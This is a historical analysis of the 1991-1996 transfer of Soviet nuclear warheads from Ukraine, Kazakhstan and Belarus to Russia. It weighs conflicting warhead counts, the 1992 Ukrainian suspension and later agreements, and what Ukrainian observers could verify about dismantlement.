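*Komsomolskaya Pravda* reported that 2,390 tactical weapons were still in Ukraine after 57 per cent had gone. If those were the remaining 43 per cent, Ukraine originally had about 5,560 tactical weapons. Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth, said after the last tactical shipment that some 2,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds remained in Ukraine, roughly a third of the number there in late 1991. That implies a starting total of about 6,000, of which about 4,000 had left.

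A remark by another general suggests that the newspaper's figure was wrong. On 6 May 1992 Vitaly Yakovlev of the 12th Main Directorate said that the last transfer from Ukraine had moved about 1,000 tactical weapons. His colleague Sergei Zelentsov had said in March that 57 per cent had already left. If Yakovlev's 1,000 were the other 43 per cent, Ukraine had started with about 2,300, which is close to Kravchuk's total and not far below the army newspaper's. It is also close to 2,390, so the *Komsomolskaya Pravda* reporter may have mistaken the starting total for the number still in Ukraine.

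This reconstruction depends on what Yakovlev meant by "the last transfer", and the percentage and the count came from the same directorate. The chronology's entry for 5 May 1992 is also ambiguous. It gives "about 2,000" in brackets beside the shipment of the last tactical weapons, which could mean the final batch or the whole withdrawal. If 2,000 was the final 43 per cent, the starting total was about 4,650.

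Some of the smaller differences may come from counting on different dates. According to Budjeryn's doctoral dissertation, the Soviet military had been taking tactical weapons out of Ukraine since September 1991, perhaps earlier. An autumn count should therefore be higher than a January one, but none of the officials gave a date for his total.

The American totals for the three republics also changed. In 1994 the Pentagon said that over 4,000 tactical weapons had returned to Russia from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, but in 1997 it said that the three had held roughly 2,600 in 1991. In February 1992 Russian specialists had said that about 6,500 tactical warheads were on their way to Russia, though that number may have included some from other republics.

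Belarus had far fewer. The White House said in 1996 that Belarus had held more than 500 warheads of all kinds in 1991. Handler subtracts the 81 to 225 that other sources counted as strategic to get 275 to 419 tactical ones. Budjeryn's 2022 article says only that there were more than 100.

Later writers have not narrowed the range for Ukraine. Budjeryn's article puts the number of tactical weapons there at about 2,600, while NTI gives 2,650 to 4,200. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, gave 2,800 to 4,200 when it interviewed Oleksandr Skipalskiy, Ukraine's military intelligence chief in the 1990s, about the transfer decades later. Kravchuk was president at the time, yet his figure of 2,200 is below both ranges. If Russia had announced the arrival of 2,200 warheads from Ukraine, nobody outside the directorate could have said whether that was all of them or only about half.

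### The trains

The Soviet military moved warheads by truck over short distances and by rail over long ones. Yevhen Marchuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, told the *Washington Post* in December 1991 that each rail car carried no more than two tactical warheads. A specialist at a Russian weapons laboratory said that an average train carried 50, and the strategic warheads that left Ukraine later seem to have travelled 60 at a time. Handler calculates from these figures that a train had 25 to 30 nuclear cars.

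Other reports describe much smaller loads. A nuclear train that broke down in eastern Germany in 1991 reportedly had five nuclear cars, and the Russian officer who described trains padded with camouflage cars said that only one or two carried weapons. At two warheads per car, those trains held between two and ten warheads. Moving 2,500 warheads would take 50 trains at 50 warheads each but more than 600 at four each, so an analyst trying to count the shipments from satellite pictures would have needed to know which kind of train each one showed.

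Routine warhead shipments made the count harder. Handler estimates that the Soviet Union shipped at least 4,000 to 6,000 warheads a year in the 1980s, as old ones went back to the plants for maintenance or recycling and replacements came out. KGB reports for 1985, 1986 and 1988 mention 2,500 to 3,000 guarded trains a year carrying nuclear and other special weapons. An observer who spotted every train leaving Ukraine would still have had to subtract any warheads that came back.

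The United States had little part in the shipments of tactical warheads. Its first tangible aid for warhead transport, 125 protective nylon ballistic blankets, reached Moscow on 23 June 1992, almost seven weeks after the last tactical warhead left Ukraine.

### Did Ukraine's suspension stop the trains?

Kravchuk suspended the shipments of tactical warheads on 23 February 1992 and announced this on 12 March, saying he had no assurance that Russia was destroying them. He and Yeltsin signed an agreement on the removals in April, and on 6 May Russia announced that the last tactical warhead had left Ukraine. Historians disagree about what happened in between.

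Mitchell Reiss, an American scholar of nonproliferation, argued in *Bridled Ambition* (1995) that Kravchuk had not stopped the removals. As Handler summarises his account, the Russian schedule already included a break of a few weeks after 23 February. Russia then ignored Kravchuk and resumed the removals in late March, as planned. The Ukrainian military had only a "rudimentary ability to monitor the withdrawals", so it did not realise that all the weapons had left until Russia said so.

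Budjeryn instead dates the resumption of the transfers to after the April agreement, in both her dissertation and her later article. The article cites her 2017 interview with Kravchuk for this, but he is a weak source on the point because he would not have known about any trains that left in March without his consent. Her dissertation supports the rest of Reiss's account. Kravchuk was visiting Washington on 6 May when he learned from journalists' questions at a press conference that the withdrawal was complete. She also doubts that Ukraine could have impeded the transfers and thinks the halt may have coincided with a planned Russian pause.

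Skipalskiy's recollection fits Reiss's date better. He told RFE/RL that Marchuk took the president a report arguing against the removals, and that the work then stopped for two weeks before resuming "without any explanation". Two weeks from Kravchuk's announcement would be 26 March. But Skipalskiy did not date the pause, and he was speaking long afterwards about a decision he had opposed.

The speed of the final shipments also supports Reiss. About 1,000 warheads were left when the pause began, if Yakovlev's figure is right. Sources date the April agreement anywhere from the 10th to the 16th, so moving them all after it would have required shipping 1,200 to 1,500 a month. The whole Soviet rail fleet could have managed that only at its crisis rate, since its normal capacity was about 800 a month. If the trains had started again in late March, 750 a month would have been enough. This argument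 depends on the Russian experts' estimate that the fleet had 120 to 160 cars. In late 1996 General Igor Valynkin of the 12th Main Directorate expected 362 cars to remain in service in 2000, even though the directorate had retired 223 since 1993 and received only 38 new ones. With a fleet of that size, Russia could have moved the remaining warheads in three weeks.

The people guarding and loading the warheads in Ukraine did not answer to the Ukrainian government. Skipalskiy recalled Russian crews who worked "fast and around the clock", and officers in Ukraine who followed orders because their superiors told them that Kyiv had agreed. Local officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region objected to the removals but did not stop them. Four central warhead depots stood on Ukrainian territory, and according to Budjeryn their guards had taken the Ukrainian military oath by mid-1993, a year after the tactical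 weapons had left. So when Kravchuk announced in early 1992 that 35 per cent had gone, and then half, he was probably repeating what Russian or Commonwealth officers had told him. If so, Ukraine's count of departures and Russia's count of arrivals both came from the directorate, and comparing them would not have been an independent check.

### Strategic warheads and the treaty lists

The START I lists gave outsiders a much better starting point for counting strategic warheads, but American and Russian officials still gave totals for the three republics ranging from about 3,000 to 3,600. Handler attributes the variation to which list and counting rule were used, and gives five estimates for the end of 1991.

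| Method | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 list, START I rules | 1,514 | 1,360 | 54 | 2,928 |
| Updated list, START I rules | 1,594 | 1,360 | 81 | 3,035 |
| September 1990 list, START II loads | 1,734 | 1,410 | 54 | 3,198 |
| Updated list, START II loads | 1,820 | 1,410 | 81 | 3,311 |
| Pentagon briefing, 1996 | 1,984 | 1,462 | 225 | 3,671 |

The updated list adds 27 SS-25 missiles in Belarus and a net ten bombers in Ukraine, all of which arrived after September 1990. The counting rules differ only for bombers. START I counted eight warheads for each Soviet bomber with cruise missiles and one for any other bomber, whereas START II used more realistic loads of 6, 12 or 16, depending on the aircraft. The first four methods therefore give the same count for the missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but their counts for Ukraine's bombers range from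 274 to 580 warheads.

The Pentagon briefing's figure of 225 for Belarus is harder to explain. Belarus had 81 single-warhead missiles, so the figure makes sense only if it includes spares or other weapons in storage. The highest total in the table is 743 warheads above the lowest, a difference of a quarter.

No outside observer was sure when the bomber weapons left Ukraine, either. In November 1993 Maslin said that Ukraine still had 600 warheads for bombers. A year earlier, Colonel Valery Izmalkov, a Ukrainian member of parliament, had claimed that they went to Russia with the tactical weapons in the spring of 1992. The lists of what left Ukraine that spring include air-launched cruise missiles. If Izmalkov was right, some of the 2,000 to 2,600 "tactical" warheads may have been strategic ones, and adding the two official totals would count them twice.

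Even for the missile warheads in Kazakhstan, which should have been the easiest to count, the figures disagree. Under the treaty, Kazakhstan's 104 SS-18 missiles counted as 1,040 warheads. In February 1995 General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said that 632 warheads had left the country and 266 remained. That makes 898, which is 142 fewer than the treaty figure.

Handler thinks Sergeyev meant the missile warheads and offers two possible explanations. Some of the SS-18s may have been versions that carried fewer than ten warheads, or the Soviet military may have removed some warheads before the country collapsed. The first explanation would not require many unusual missiles. If 16 of the 104 had carried one warhead each instead of ten, the total would have been 144 lower. Both explanations are innocent and plausible, but to confirm either, an inspector would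 have needed a record of each missile's actual load, which START I's fixed numbers did not provide.

### What the United States knew about arrivals

American officials had more information about the strategic shipments than about the tactical ones. Kravchuk had sent Clinton a secret letter in January 1994 with a schedule for removing the warheads from Ukraine. Missiles and bombers were visible, and after START I entered into force in December 1994, the treaty's data exchanges recorded how many remained.

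The reported shipments from Ukraine in 1994 are consistent with one another. Ukraine's defence minister said that 300 warheads had left by 11 August. An American official, Ashton Carter, gave 360 in early October, and Sergeyev gave 420 the following February. These are exactly five, six and seven trainloads of 60. A US-Russian commission reported in December that the schedule called for 422 that year. Sergeyev's number nearly matches the schedule and is about as close to a Russian receipt as the public record comes. But all the parties knew the schedule and the size of a trainload, so they could have calculated these figures without anyone in Russia checking what was in the train cars.

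American totals for all three republics rose less smoothly.

| Date | Official or source | Strategic warheads returned to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | William Perry, defence secretary | Almost 900 |
| March 1995 | Harold Smith, Pentagon | Over 1,000 |
| May 1995 | Walter Slocombe, Pentagon | Over 2,100 |
| November 1995 | Smith | 2,000, corrected to 2,800 |
| February 1996 | Pentagon briefing data | 2,453 (by subtraction) |
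| Early March 1996 | Perry | Over 2,800 |
| Late March 1996 | Susan Koch, Pentagon | 2,883 |

Smith, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, gave both of his November figures in the same congressional testimony. The first was probably a slip or an old number, since it was lower than the total Slocombe had given six months earlier. If Smith had not corrected it himself, Congress would have had a record that was wrong by 800 warheads and no Russian receipts to check it against.

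Koch's figure of 2,883 is probably a sum of separate figures for the three countries rather than a count. Ukrainian officials had told the Pentagon that about 1,410 warheads had gone back to Russia by December 1995. Kazakhstan had no warheads left by then, and START II loads put its original total at 1,410 as well. Belarus had sent back 63 of its 81 single-warhead missiles. These numbers add up to exactly 2,883. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the Pentagon combined Ukraine's own figure with calculations from treaty loads for the other two. Slocombe's statement in May 1995 that "over 1,400" had come from Kazakhstan is consistent with this. If Sergeyev's figure of 898 missile warheads were correct, only 1,268 could have arrived from Kazakhstan, even with 370 for the bombers.

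Estimates of how many warheads remained in early 1996 also depended on the starting total. The February briefing data listed 1,218 warheads still in Ukraine and Belarus. In March, Koch told senators in writing that fewer than 500 had remained in Ukraine in February, and under questioning she put the number at slightly over 300, including 18 in Belarus. Her department ran the programme that helped pay for the removals, and its figures for that month differed by about 900 warheads.

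The last 18 warheads in Belarus, delayed when Lukashenko halted withdrawals, were a small test of American intelligence. In August 1995, *Defense News* reported that American experts saw indications that Belarus might already have shipped all its warheads back. The Pentagon later said that 18 missiles and their warheads were still there in December. For months, outsiders disagreed about whether the warheads were in Belarus or Russia, even though there were so few and the missiles were on the treaty's list.

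American officers first saw the inside of an operational Russian warhead store in October 1997, when Sergeyev took General Habiger to one at the Kostroma missile base. Habiger visited a national-level depot, near Saratov, in June 1998. By then the last warhead from Belarus had been in Russia for a year and a half, and Habiger could not have told from a tour which of the weapons had come from the other republics.

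### Claims of missing warheads

In January 1992 the British *Daily Mail* reported that Kazakhstan had sold nuclear weapons or components to Iran, and in March the German magazine *Stern* claimed that weapons had reached Iran. Kazakhstan's foreign ministry called the reports a "nuclear bluff". On 17 March Zelentsov denied that any tactical warhead was missing and said that the last one had left Kazakhstan the year before. According to Budjeryn, Nazarbayev later admitted that representatives of Iran and "some Arab states" had visited in early 1992 and shown interest in the missiles.

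The visits make the rumours easier to understand, but they are not evidence of a sale, and no warhead from Kazakhstan has been found in Iran. Zelentsov's denial relied on the withdrawal having finished in 1991, but Reiss dates the removal of Kazakhstan's tactical weapons to the end of January 1992, the month in which the *Daily Mail* ran its story. Handler may well be right to suggest that some accounts confused tactical weapons with the air-launched strategic ones. To settle the matter, though, Russia would have had to list the tactical warheads in Kazakhstan and show where each had gone.

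James Baker's story of the "three sets" of tactical weapons in Turkmenistan in February 1992 raises a similar problem with dates, because Zelentsov said that by the end of 1991 only Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had such weapons. Baker's account does not establish that the Turkmen weapons had left, since a deactivated weapon may still be in its bunker. It also doesn't give the number of weapons, because a "set" could be one weapon or a whole unit's supply. The episode seems more like a failure to keep the Turkmens informed than a loss of weapons, but neither Baker's account nor Zelentsov's shows when the weapons reached Russia.

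Russia's own leaders could also be unsure. In early 1992 Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi said that nuclear weapons remained in the Transcaucasus. General Viktor Samsonov, who had commanded the military district there, replied that they had all left before the summer of 1990, and that he had checked again after hearing Rutskoi. Samsonov was better placed to know and was probably right, but outsiders had to choose between two senior Russians by judging who was more credible.

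The best-known claim came in 1997, when Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could not account for many of its suitcase-sized nuclear devices. In May he told visiting American congressmen that 84 out of 132 were missing, and in September he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that more than 100 out of about 250 were. Russian officials replied that every weapon was secure, and some said that such devices had never existed. Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to Yeltsin, then said that the KGB had ordered them, in which case the defence ministry might not have had them in its inventory.

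Lebed's changing numbers are a good reason to doubt him, and none of the supposedly missing devices has ever surfaced. The official replies were not much better as evidence, because officials who said that nothing was missing were comparing the stock with a list that only their side could read. Outside estimates varied too widely to settle the question. Portable devices would probably have been counted with nuclear mines, and American intelligence estimated 50 to 200 of those in 1991, while Arbatov estimated 700. A stock of either 132 or 250 was therefore possible. A mismatch between the stock and the list also need not mean theft. The treaty's figure for Kazakhstan differs from Sergeyev's by 142 warheads, more than the 84 devices Lebed said were missing, and Handler could explain that difference without supposing that anyone had lost a warhead.

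## Ukraine's demand to watch the warheads destroyed

Ukraine's leaders wanted Russia to destroy the warheads it took out of their country, and they wanted Ukrainians to watch. In April 1992 they obtained a written right to send observers. By then more than half of the tactical warheads had already left Ukraine, and later Ukrainian accounts differ about how much the observers saw.

### Why removal was not enough

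Ukrainian leaders at first hoped to have the weapons destroyed in Ukraine. Kravchuk visited Washington in September 1991, while he was still chairman of the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada. Popadiuk (1996), who became US ambassador in Kyiv after the visit, recounts in *American-Ukrainian Nuclear Relations* that Kravchuk had reservations about shipping nuclear weapons to other republics for dismantlement. Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the Rada's foreign affairs committee and travelled with him, said the weapons should be destroyed in Ukraine, and Kravchuk agreed. Yeltsin had said earlier that month that the missiles in Ukraine should go to Russia.

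On 24 October the Rada declared that Ukraine would give up its nuclear weapons, but in two stages. According to Budjeryn's dissertation, Ukraine would negotiate with Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan about destroying the weapons covered by START I. It would negotiate separately about all the others, including the tactical ones, with "interested parties" through existing multilateral disarmament bodies. So the Rada was already thinking of involving foreign governments in the destruction of the tactical weapons two months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

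Foreign Minister Anatoliy Zlenko partly conceded on 30 October, when he signed a protocol with his Russian counterpart, Andrei Kozyrev, accepting that a central authority should control and dismantle the weapons. He added a condition in a statement the next day. According to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, he said that Ukraine wanted the weapons destroyed as well as moved, and wanted "full guarantees" that nobody would use them in the meantime.

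The condition made sense for Ukraine because a warhead that went to Russia and stayed intact would belong to the neighbour that many Ukrainian politicians feared most. Russia could meet Ukraine's other demands, chiefly compensation and security guarantees, with money and signed commitments, but to show that it had destroyed a warhead, it would have to give observers access.

Ukraine also depended on Russia to destroy the warheads. In January 1992 Kravchuk said that the former Soviet Union had only one specialised centre for destroying nuclear missiles, in the Urals. A month later Boris Nikopelov, an official of the Russian atomic ministry, named Chelyabinsk and Tomsk as places involved in dismantling weapons. Handler's satellite pictures of warhead production plants show other sites, at Nizhnyaya Tura, Yuryuzan and Sarov. These accounts may not conflict, since different sites could handle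 different stages of dismantlement. But a government that wanted to send observers would first have had to find out from Russia where to send them.

### The suspension

Kravchuk was at first "not worried" about sending weapons to Russia for decommissioning, according to *Ukraine Special Weapons*, a country profile from the Federation of American Scientists. In December 1991 Ukraine and Russia signed an agreement on transporting the weapons, which set 1 July 1992 as the date for their destruction.

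The shipments stopped on 23 February 1992, and Kravchuk announced the halt at a press conference on 12 March. Popadiuk says the Ukrainians had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the weapons and feared that they might end up in the wrong hands.

The gap of more than two weeks between these dates is odd. On 27 February, four days after the trains stopped, Kravchuk told President Bush in a 20-minute phone call that Ukraine would meet its goal of withdrawing all the tactical weapons. He may have been hiding a decision he had already made, but the call fits Reiss's account better. The date of 23 February, which General Zelentsov gave in a radio interview on 14 March, is also when the planned Russian pause that Reiss describes began. Kravchuk may have decided in March, while the trains were already idle, and then announced that they would not start again.

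Kravchuk told foreign reporters on 28 April that moving nuclear weapons from one country to another did not reduce the number in the world, so the main aim should be to destroy them. He had some grounds for concern. Reiss attributes the delays in dismantlement to a backlog at the Russian plants. On the day of Kravchuk's announcement, a Moscow newspaper printed an interview with Gennady Novikov, a security specialist at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory, who said the warheads were going to old bases that were not designed to hold more. At least some of the weapons leaving the republics were therefore going into storage, and the Ukrainians had no way to tell how long they would stay there.

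Budjeryn accepts that the concern may have been valid but thinks it was "certainly not the full story". Ukraine was then trying to take command of the former Soviet forces on its territory, and officers loyal to Moscow were resisting. On 29 January the commander of the Black Sea Fleet refused to receive a delegation from Kyiv. On 13 February six bombers left a Ukrainian base, supposedly to train in Belarus, but flew on to Russia and were never returned. In Budjeryn's reading, Kravchuk stopped the warhead shipments to gain leverage in this struggle.

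The debate in the Rada supports her. On 8 April the members talked mostly about the fleet, Crimea and the behaviour of Russian politicians. Volodymyr Tolubko, a general who had commanded a missile division, called the country's non-nuclear declaration "romantic and premature" and received an ovation. The next day the Rada backed keeping the halt in place until an "international mechanism", with Ukrainian participation, could confirm that Russia was dismantling the weapons.

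The two motives are compatible. Ukraine's government had just lost six bombers to Russia, so it had good reason to wonder what happened to a warhead once it crossed the same border. The political motive matters more here because it helps explain why Kyiv settled for much less than an international mechanism within days of the vote.

### Moscow, Washington and Minsk

Russia responded by disputing Ukraine's claim to the weapons. *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history by the American diplomat Steven Pifer that Equipo Nizkor copied online, describes a very difficult meeting between Kravchuk and Yeltsin at a summit of the Commonwealth of Independent States. The Russians said they owned all former Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Ukrainians rejected this. If the warheads were Russia's, Ukraine's only claim to watch their destruction was the undefined "joint control" that the four republics had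 agreed to in December.

The Bush administration was alarmed, especially after the telephone call. Secretary of State Baker warned that it would be hard to give economic aid to former Soviet states that did not keep their nuclear commitments, but the administration did little to back up this warning. On 8 April it certified to Congress that Ukraine was eligible for American money to dismantle its weapons, although the suspension was still officially in force. Popadiuk says that the officials preparing for Kravchuk's visit to Washington in May never discussed tying economic aid to the warheads.

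American and Ukrainian aims also differed. Baker wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, and moving the warheads to Russia was enough to achieve that. In his account of the call on 27 February, Pifer explains the "elimination" of Ukraine's tactical weapons as their "transfer to Russia". Washington could therefore consider the job finished when the last train crossed the border, but Ukraine also wanted to watch the warheads being destroyed.

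Belarus had a similar complaint but did much less about it. In January its deputy foreign minister, Uladzimir Syan'ko, told an American delegation that his country wanted to take part in all decisions about the weapons on its territory until they were dismantled. On 14 March, two days after Kravchuk's announcement, the acting defence minister, Petr Chaus, said that Belarus was worried about the weapons it had sent to Russia, because it had little information about where or how Russia would destroy them.

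Belarus did not suspend its shipments of tactical weapons, and they were all gone by the end of April. Budjeryn writes that Belarus made no special deal with Russia and received no benefits in return, which she attributes to the country's politics. Communists dominated the parliament and drew little distinction between Belarus and Russia, and the leadership wanted Moscow to take over an expensive military inheritance. Stanislau Shushkevich, the parliament's speaker, told members in February 1993 that "we have nothing to do with these weapons". He was talking about control of the strategic missiles still in the country, but Belarus had just as little say over the tactical weapons that had left.

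### The April 1992 agreement

Kravchuk and Yeltsin settled the dispute in April with an agreement and accompanying protocols. Handler, Popadiuk and the chronology date it to 16 April. Budjeryn's dissertation gives 11 April, and Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, gives 18 April. The US Senate Armed Services Committee printed a translation in the record of its hearings on the START treaties that August.

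The title refers to moving nuclear munitions from Ukraine to "Central Pre-Factory Bases" in Russia in order to dismantle and destroy them. A pre-factory base is a depot beside a warhead plant, so a warhead could reach its destination under the agreement and still be intact. The main provisions, as later accounts describe them, were these:

- **Removal.** All the tactical weapons would leave Ukraine by 1 July 1992, the date that the republics had already accepted in December.
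- **Observers.** Ukrainian observers could attend at the demolition sites in Russia. Budjeryn calls the provisions for this "specific".
- **Joint commission.** Popadiuk says that the agreement set up a Russian-Ukrainian commission to monitor both the transfer and the dismantlement.
- **Control of destruction.** According to Handler, a protocol set out in detail how the two sides would control the destruction of the weapons.

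Ukraine had to give up the international supervision that the Rada had asked for only days before. According to Pifer, Moscow agreed instead to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling. Other governments would not see the results for themselves and would depend on what Russia and Ukraine chose to tell them.

These accounts are too general to show how strong Ukraine's monitoring right was. They don't specify whether observers could enter the hall where workers opened the warheads or had to wait at the depot, or how much notice they had to give. They also don't mention any record that observers could take home, such as a list of serial numbers or a signed certificate for each warhead. "Monitoring" could mean following a numbered warhead into the hall and seeing the parts come out, or receiving a monthly total in an office at the gate. An observer would learn far more from the first than from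 the second.

Budjeryn asks why Russia agreed at all. If Ukraine could not have stopped the trains, as she suspects, Yeltsin had no obvious reason to make "even token concessions". He may have agreed because he was giving up little. Russia would still hold the warheads, run the plants and keep the records. In exchange, Kravchuk would drop a public accusation that had embarrassed Moscow while the two countries were also quarrelling over the fleet.

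The new arrangements soon failed to keep Ukraine's president, Kravchuk, informed about the withdrawal. On 6 May, reporters in Washington surprised him with the news that it was complete. He replied that about half of the weapons had gone and that the transfer was continuing. The next day he said that all had gone except those belonging to the Black Sea Fleet. If the joint commission was already monitoring the transfer, nobody had told him that it was over. Counting trains as they left Ukraine should have been much simpler than checking dismantlement at a secret plant in Russia.

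Kravchuk still wanted wider monitoring. In a letter to Bush dated 7 May, after the last train carrying the weapons had left, he noted the importance of international monitoring to confirm that nobody reused their nuclear charges. This was more than the April agreement offered.

### Reports of destruction, 1992 to 2001

Russian officials reportedly said they had eliminated 600 of the tactical warheads from Ukraine by November 1992, more than 1,300 by December 1993 and 1,500 by June 1994, with Ukrainian observers present. By these figures, the pace slowed from roughly 85 a month in the seven months after the April 1992 agreement to about 54 a month over the next 13 months and at most 33 a month over the last six.

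The slowdown makes the figures slightly more believable, since an official inventing numbers to reassure Ukraine would probably have chosen a steadier series. It also fits later evidence of trouble at the plants. In late 1996 General Valynkin of the 12th Main Directorate told a parliamentary hearing that Russia was not fulfilling its disassembly plans, and that weapons it had promised to take apart were helping to overload the stores. He did not say whether any of them had come from Ukraine.

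The share of Ukraine's tactical warheads that Russia had eliminated by June 1994 depends on how many had left Ukraine, which was never settled. It was 68 per cent if Ukraine had held 2,200, as Kravchuk said, and 36 per cent if it had held 4,200, the highest of the later estimates. The observers could not have resolved this by counting warheads at the plant, because they would also have needed to know how many were still in the depots.

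The best support for the claim that Ukrainians did monitor the work comes from their own defence ministry. Interfax's *Russia, Ukraine negotiate implementation of nuclear ammunition disposal agreements* reports that monitoring of the dismantling and destruction of Ukraine's tactical warheads took place at facilities of the Russian atomic energy ministry and ended in 2001. The news item is dated 23 July without a year, but it calls that day a Wednesday, so it is probably from 2003 or 2008. The defence ministry's press service had told Interfax about talks in Moscow to sum up the results of the transfer agreement. Viktor Taran, a section head in the General Staff's verification department, led the Ukrainian delegation.

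If the item is right, the monitoring continued for nine years after the last tactical warhead left Ukraine. Russia finished removing the weapons almost two months before the deadline, but destroying them took until the next decade.

### Skipalskiy's account

Skipalskiy, the former military intelligence chief, remembers the monitoring differently. He told RFE/RL that Kyiv had asked to follow each step of the transfer but that the Russians "didn't allow our observers to oversee this". He said the Russians showed the Ukrainians a building and told them it was the processing facility, but let none of them inside, so they did not witness the disposal of the warheads.

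His claim carries some weight because a head of military intelligence could expect to hear what Ukrainian officers had seen at a Russian nuclear plant, and he had less reason than the Russian officials to say all had gone well. But he does not say he was one of the observers. He also gives no date for the visit, so he may be describing a single trip in early 1992, before the April agreement, or the whole nine years. He was speaking some three decades later, during Russia's war against Ukraine, about a transfer he had opposed at the time.

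The Russian figures date from the period, and a signed agreement gave the observers a right to be there. Both are advantages over a late recollection. But the figures came from the side the observers were supposed to be checking, and the agreement proves only what the two governments promised. The Interfax item is stronger evidence because the Ukrainian defence ministry had no obvious interest in flattering Russia, although its officials would have been reluctant to call the monitoring worthless after their department had spent years on it.

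Both accounts may be largely true. The Interfax item says the monitoring took place "at the facilities", which would cover an officer who visited a plant, checked some paperwork and never saw a warhead opened. Russia had an ordinary reason to keep him out of the dismantling hall, since anyone who watched the work could learn how the weapon was built. Ukrainian monitors probably did go to Russian plants over several years, but it is much less certain that they saw what Skipalskiy says they were not allowed to see. A dated report by one of the observers, describing which room he stood in and what he saw there, would be better evidence than any of these statements.

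### The Trilateral Statement of 1994

Ukraine bargained over the strategic warheads from a stronger position because it still had them. According to Pifer, Kyiv wanted four main questions answered before giving them up, one of which was how, where and under what conditions Russia would eliminate them. In early 1993 Ukraine's chief negotiator, Yuriy Kostenko, was still saying that the country had not decided where the warheads should be dismantled.

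The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. According to Handler's summary, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads from its SS-19 and SS-24 missiles to Russia within ten months, and the rest in "the shortest possible time". It would also deactivate all its SS-24s within the ten months by removing their warheads. Ukrainian representatives would "supervise" the dismantling in Russia. The United States helped to broker and pay for the deal, but Handler's summary does not list it among the supervisors.

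"Supervise" suggests more authority than "observe", but Ukraine gained more from now having some control over the start of the warheads' journey. In the autumn of 1993 American officials learned that only Ukrainian forces were guarding the warheads in storage. They had assumed that Russians guarded the bunkers and Ukrainians formed an outer ring. Ukrainian officers could therefore have counted the strategic warheads and copied their markings before loading them, which Ukraine could not have done in the spring of 1992.

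Russia had reportedly dismantled 333 of the first 422 strategic warheads by December 1994, leaving 89, and 900 of about 1,000 by August 1995, leaving about 100. The backlog stayed below two trainloads of 60 while the number delivered more than doubled. By contrast, at least 700 tactical warheads were still intact two years after the last one arrived, if Kravchuk's total was right.

The order of events may explain part of the difference. In 1992 Russia had received all the tactical warheads before it had destroyed many of them, so Ukraine could no longer respond to delays by withholding warheads. In December 1994 most of the strategic warheads were still in Ukraine, which could have stopped the next train if the dismantlement plants fell behind. Russia also had a commercial reason to hurry, because it had agreed to sell the United States uranium from dismantled warheads. Either reason would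 have encouraged Russia to dismantle the warheads quickly, but also to report that it had done so whether or not it had.

### What an observer could confirm

Suppose a train brings 60 closed containers to a depot beside a Russian plant, where a Ukrainian officer meets it. Without instruments, seals or a list, he can still count the containers and confirm that the plant exists, that people are working there and that its records agree with his count. These checks have some value, because a plant that dismantled nothing would have trouble faking the work convincingly at every visit for several years.

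A Ukrainian observer cannot tell whether a container holds a warhead without measuring its radiation, and a simple measurement might show only that it holds some nuclear material. He also cannot tell whether the warhead came from Ukraine, because he has no chain of custody. A list of serial numbers drawn up before the train left would help only if he could read the number on the warhead itself, since the plant could paint any number on a container. Otherwise, he would need to find Ukrainian seals unbroken on arrival.

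The risk of counting twice is greater inside the plant. If 20 containers enter the hall one week and the same 20 return the next, still full, an officer who has not marked them will record 40. To rule this out, he would have to tag each container, watch every exit, or see the warheads dismantled. Russian secrecy was an obstacle to watching the dismantling, but tagging containers and watching exits would have revealed little about a weapon's design.

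The April agreement came so late that a complete check of the tactical warheads was almost impossible. By Zelentsov's count, 57 per cent had left Ukraine before Kravchuk announced the suspension, and no Ukrainian observer had a right to follow them. Even an excellent system of lists and seals, started on the day of the signing, could have covered only the remaining 43 per cent. For the warheads already gone, Ukraine would have had to rely on the 12th Main Directorate's own records.

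Comparing the reported totals with one another was a weak check. Russia could not have dismantled more strategic warheads from Ukraine than it had received, and the totals were consistent with that limit, with 333 dismantled out of 422 received in one case and 900 out of 1,000 in the other. But any dismantlement figure below the total received would have passed, even one that was several hundred too high.

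Ukraine also could not treat the nuclear fuel it received in return as proof that the warheads had been destroyed. The Trilateral Statement promised Ukraine 100 tons of reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in the strategic warheads. Handler concludes that this fuel did not have to contain uranium from the warheads Ukraine had given up, so Russia could have delivered all of it on time without opening any of them.

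Kravchuk's letter of 7 May 1992 raised the concern that nobody should reuse the nuclear charges. To address it, observers would also have needed to track the plutonium after dismantlement. The Soviet Union had a habit of recycling warhead material, so Ukrainians could have watched every one of their warheads being dismantled and still not have known whether the plutonium went into storage or into another weapon.

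## Working out how fast Russia dismantled warheads

Once the warheads were in Russia, the size of the remaining arsenal depended on how fast four secret plants could take them apart. For much of the 1990s, Russian officials put the rate at 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year, while American officials usually thought it was nearer 1,000 to 1,500. Over eight years, the difference between 1,000 and 3,000 a year is 16,000 warheads, about half the arsenal the Soviet Union left behind.

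### Inside the plants

Handler describes three steps in eliminating a Russian warhead. First, soldiers disabled it so that it could not produce a nuclear explosion, then moved it to a storage site, where they disabled it further before handing it over. Workers at the plant then dismantled it into parts. Finally, they destroyed the parts. A 1992 Russian-Ukrainian protocol defines destruction as demolishing or permanently deforming the parts and extracting the fissile material, so that nobody could reuse them in a weapon. Officials who announced totals did not always make clear which step they were counting.

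According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, dismantling an American weapon takes from a few days to a few weeks and roughly reverses an assembly process with about 2,000 prescribed steps. Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, said that the material from one warhead filled three or four containers. Each is about a foot high and eight inches across on the inside, small enough to leave the plant in any covered truck.

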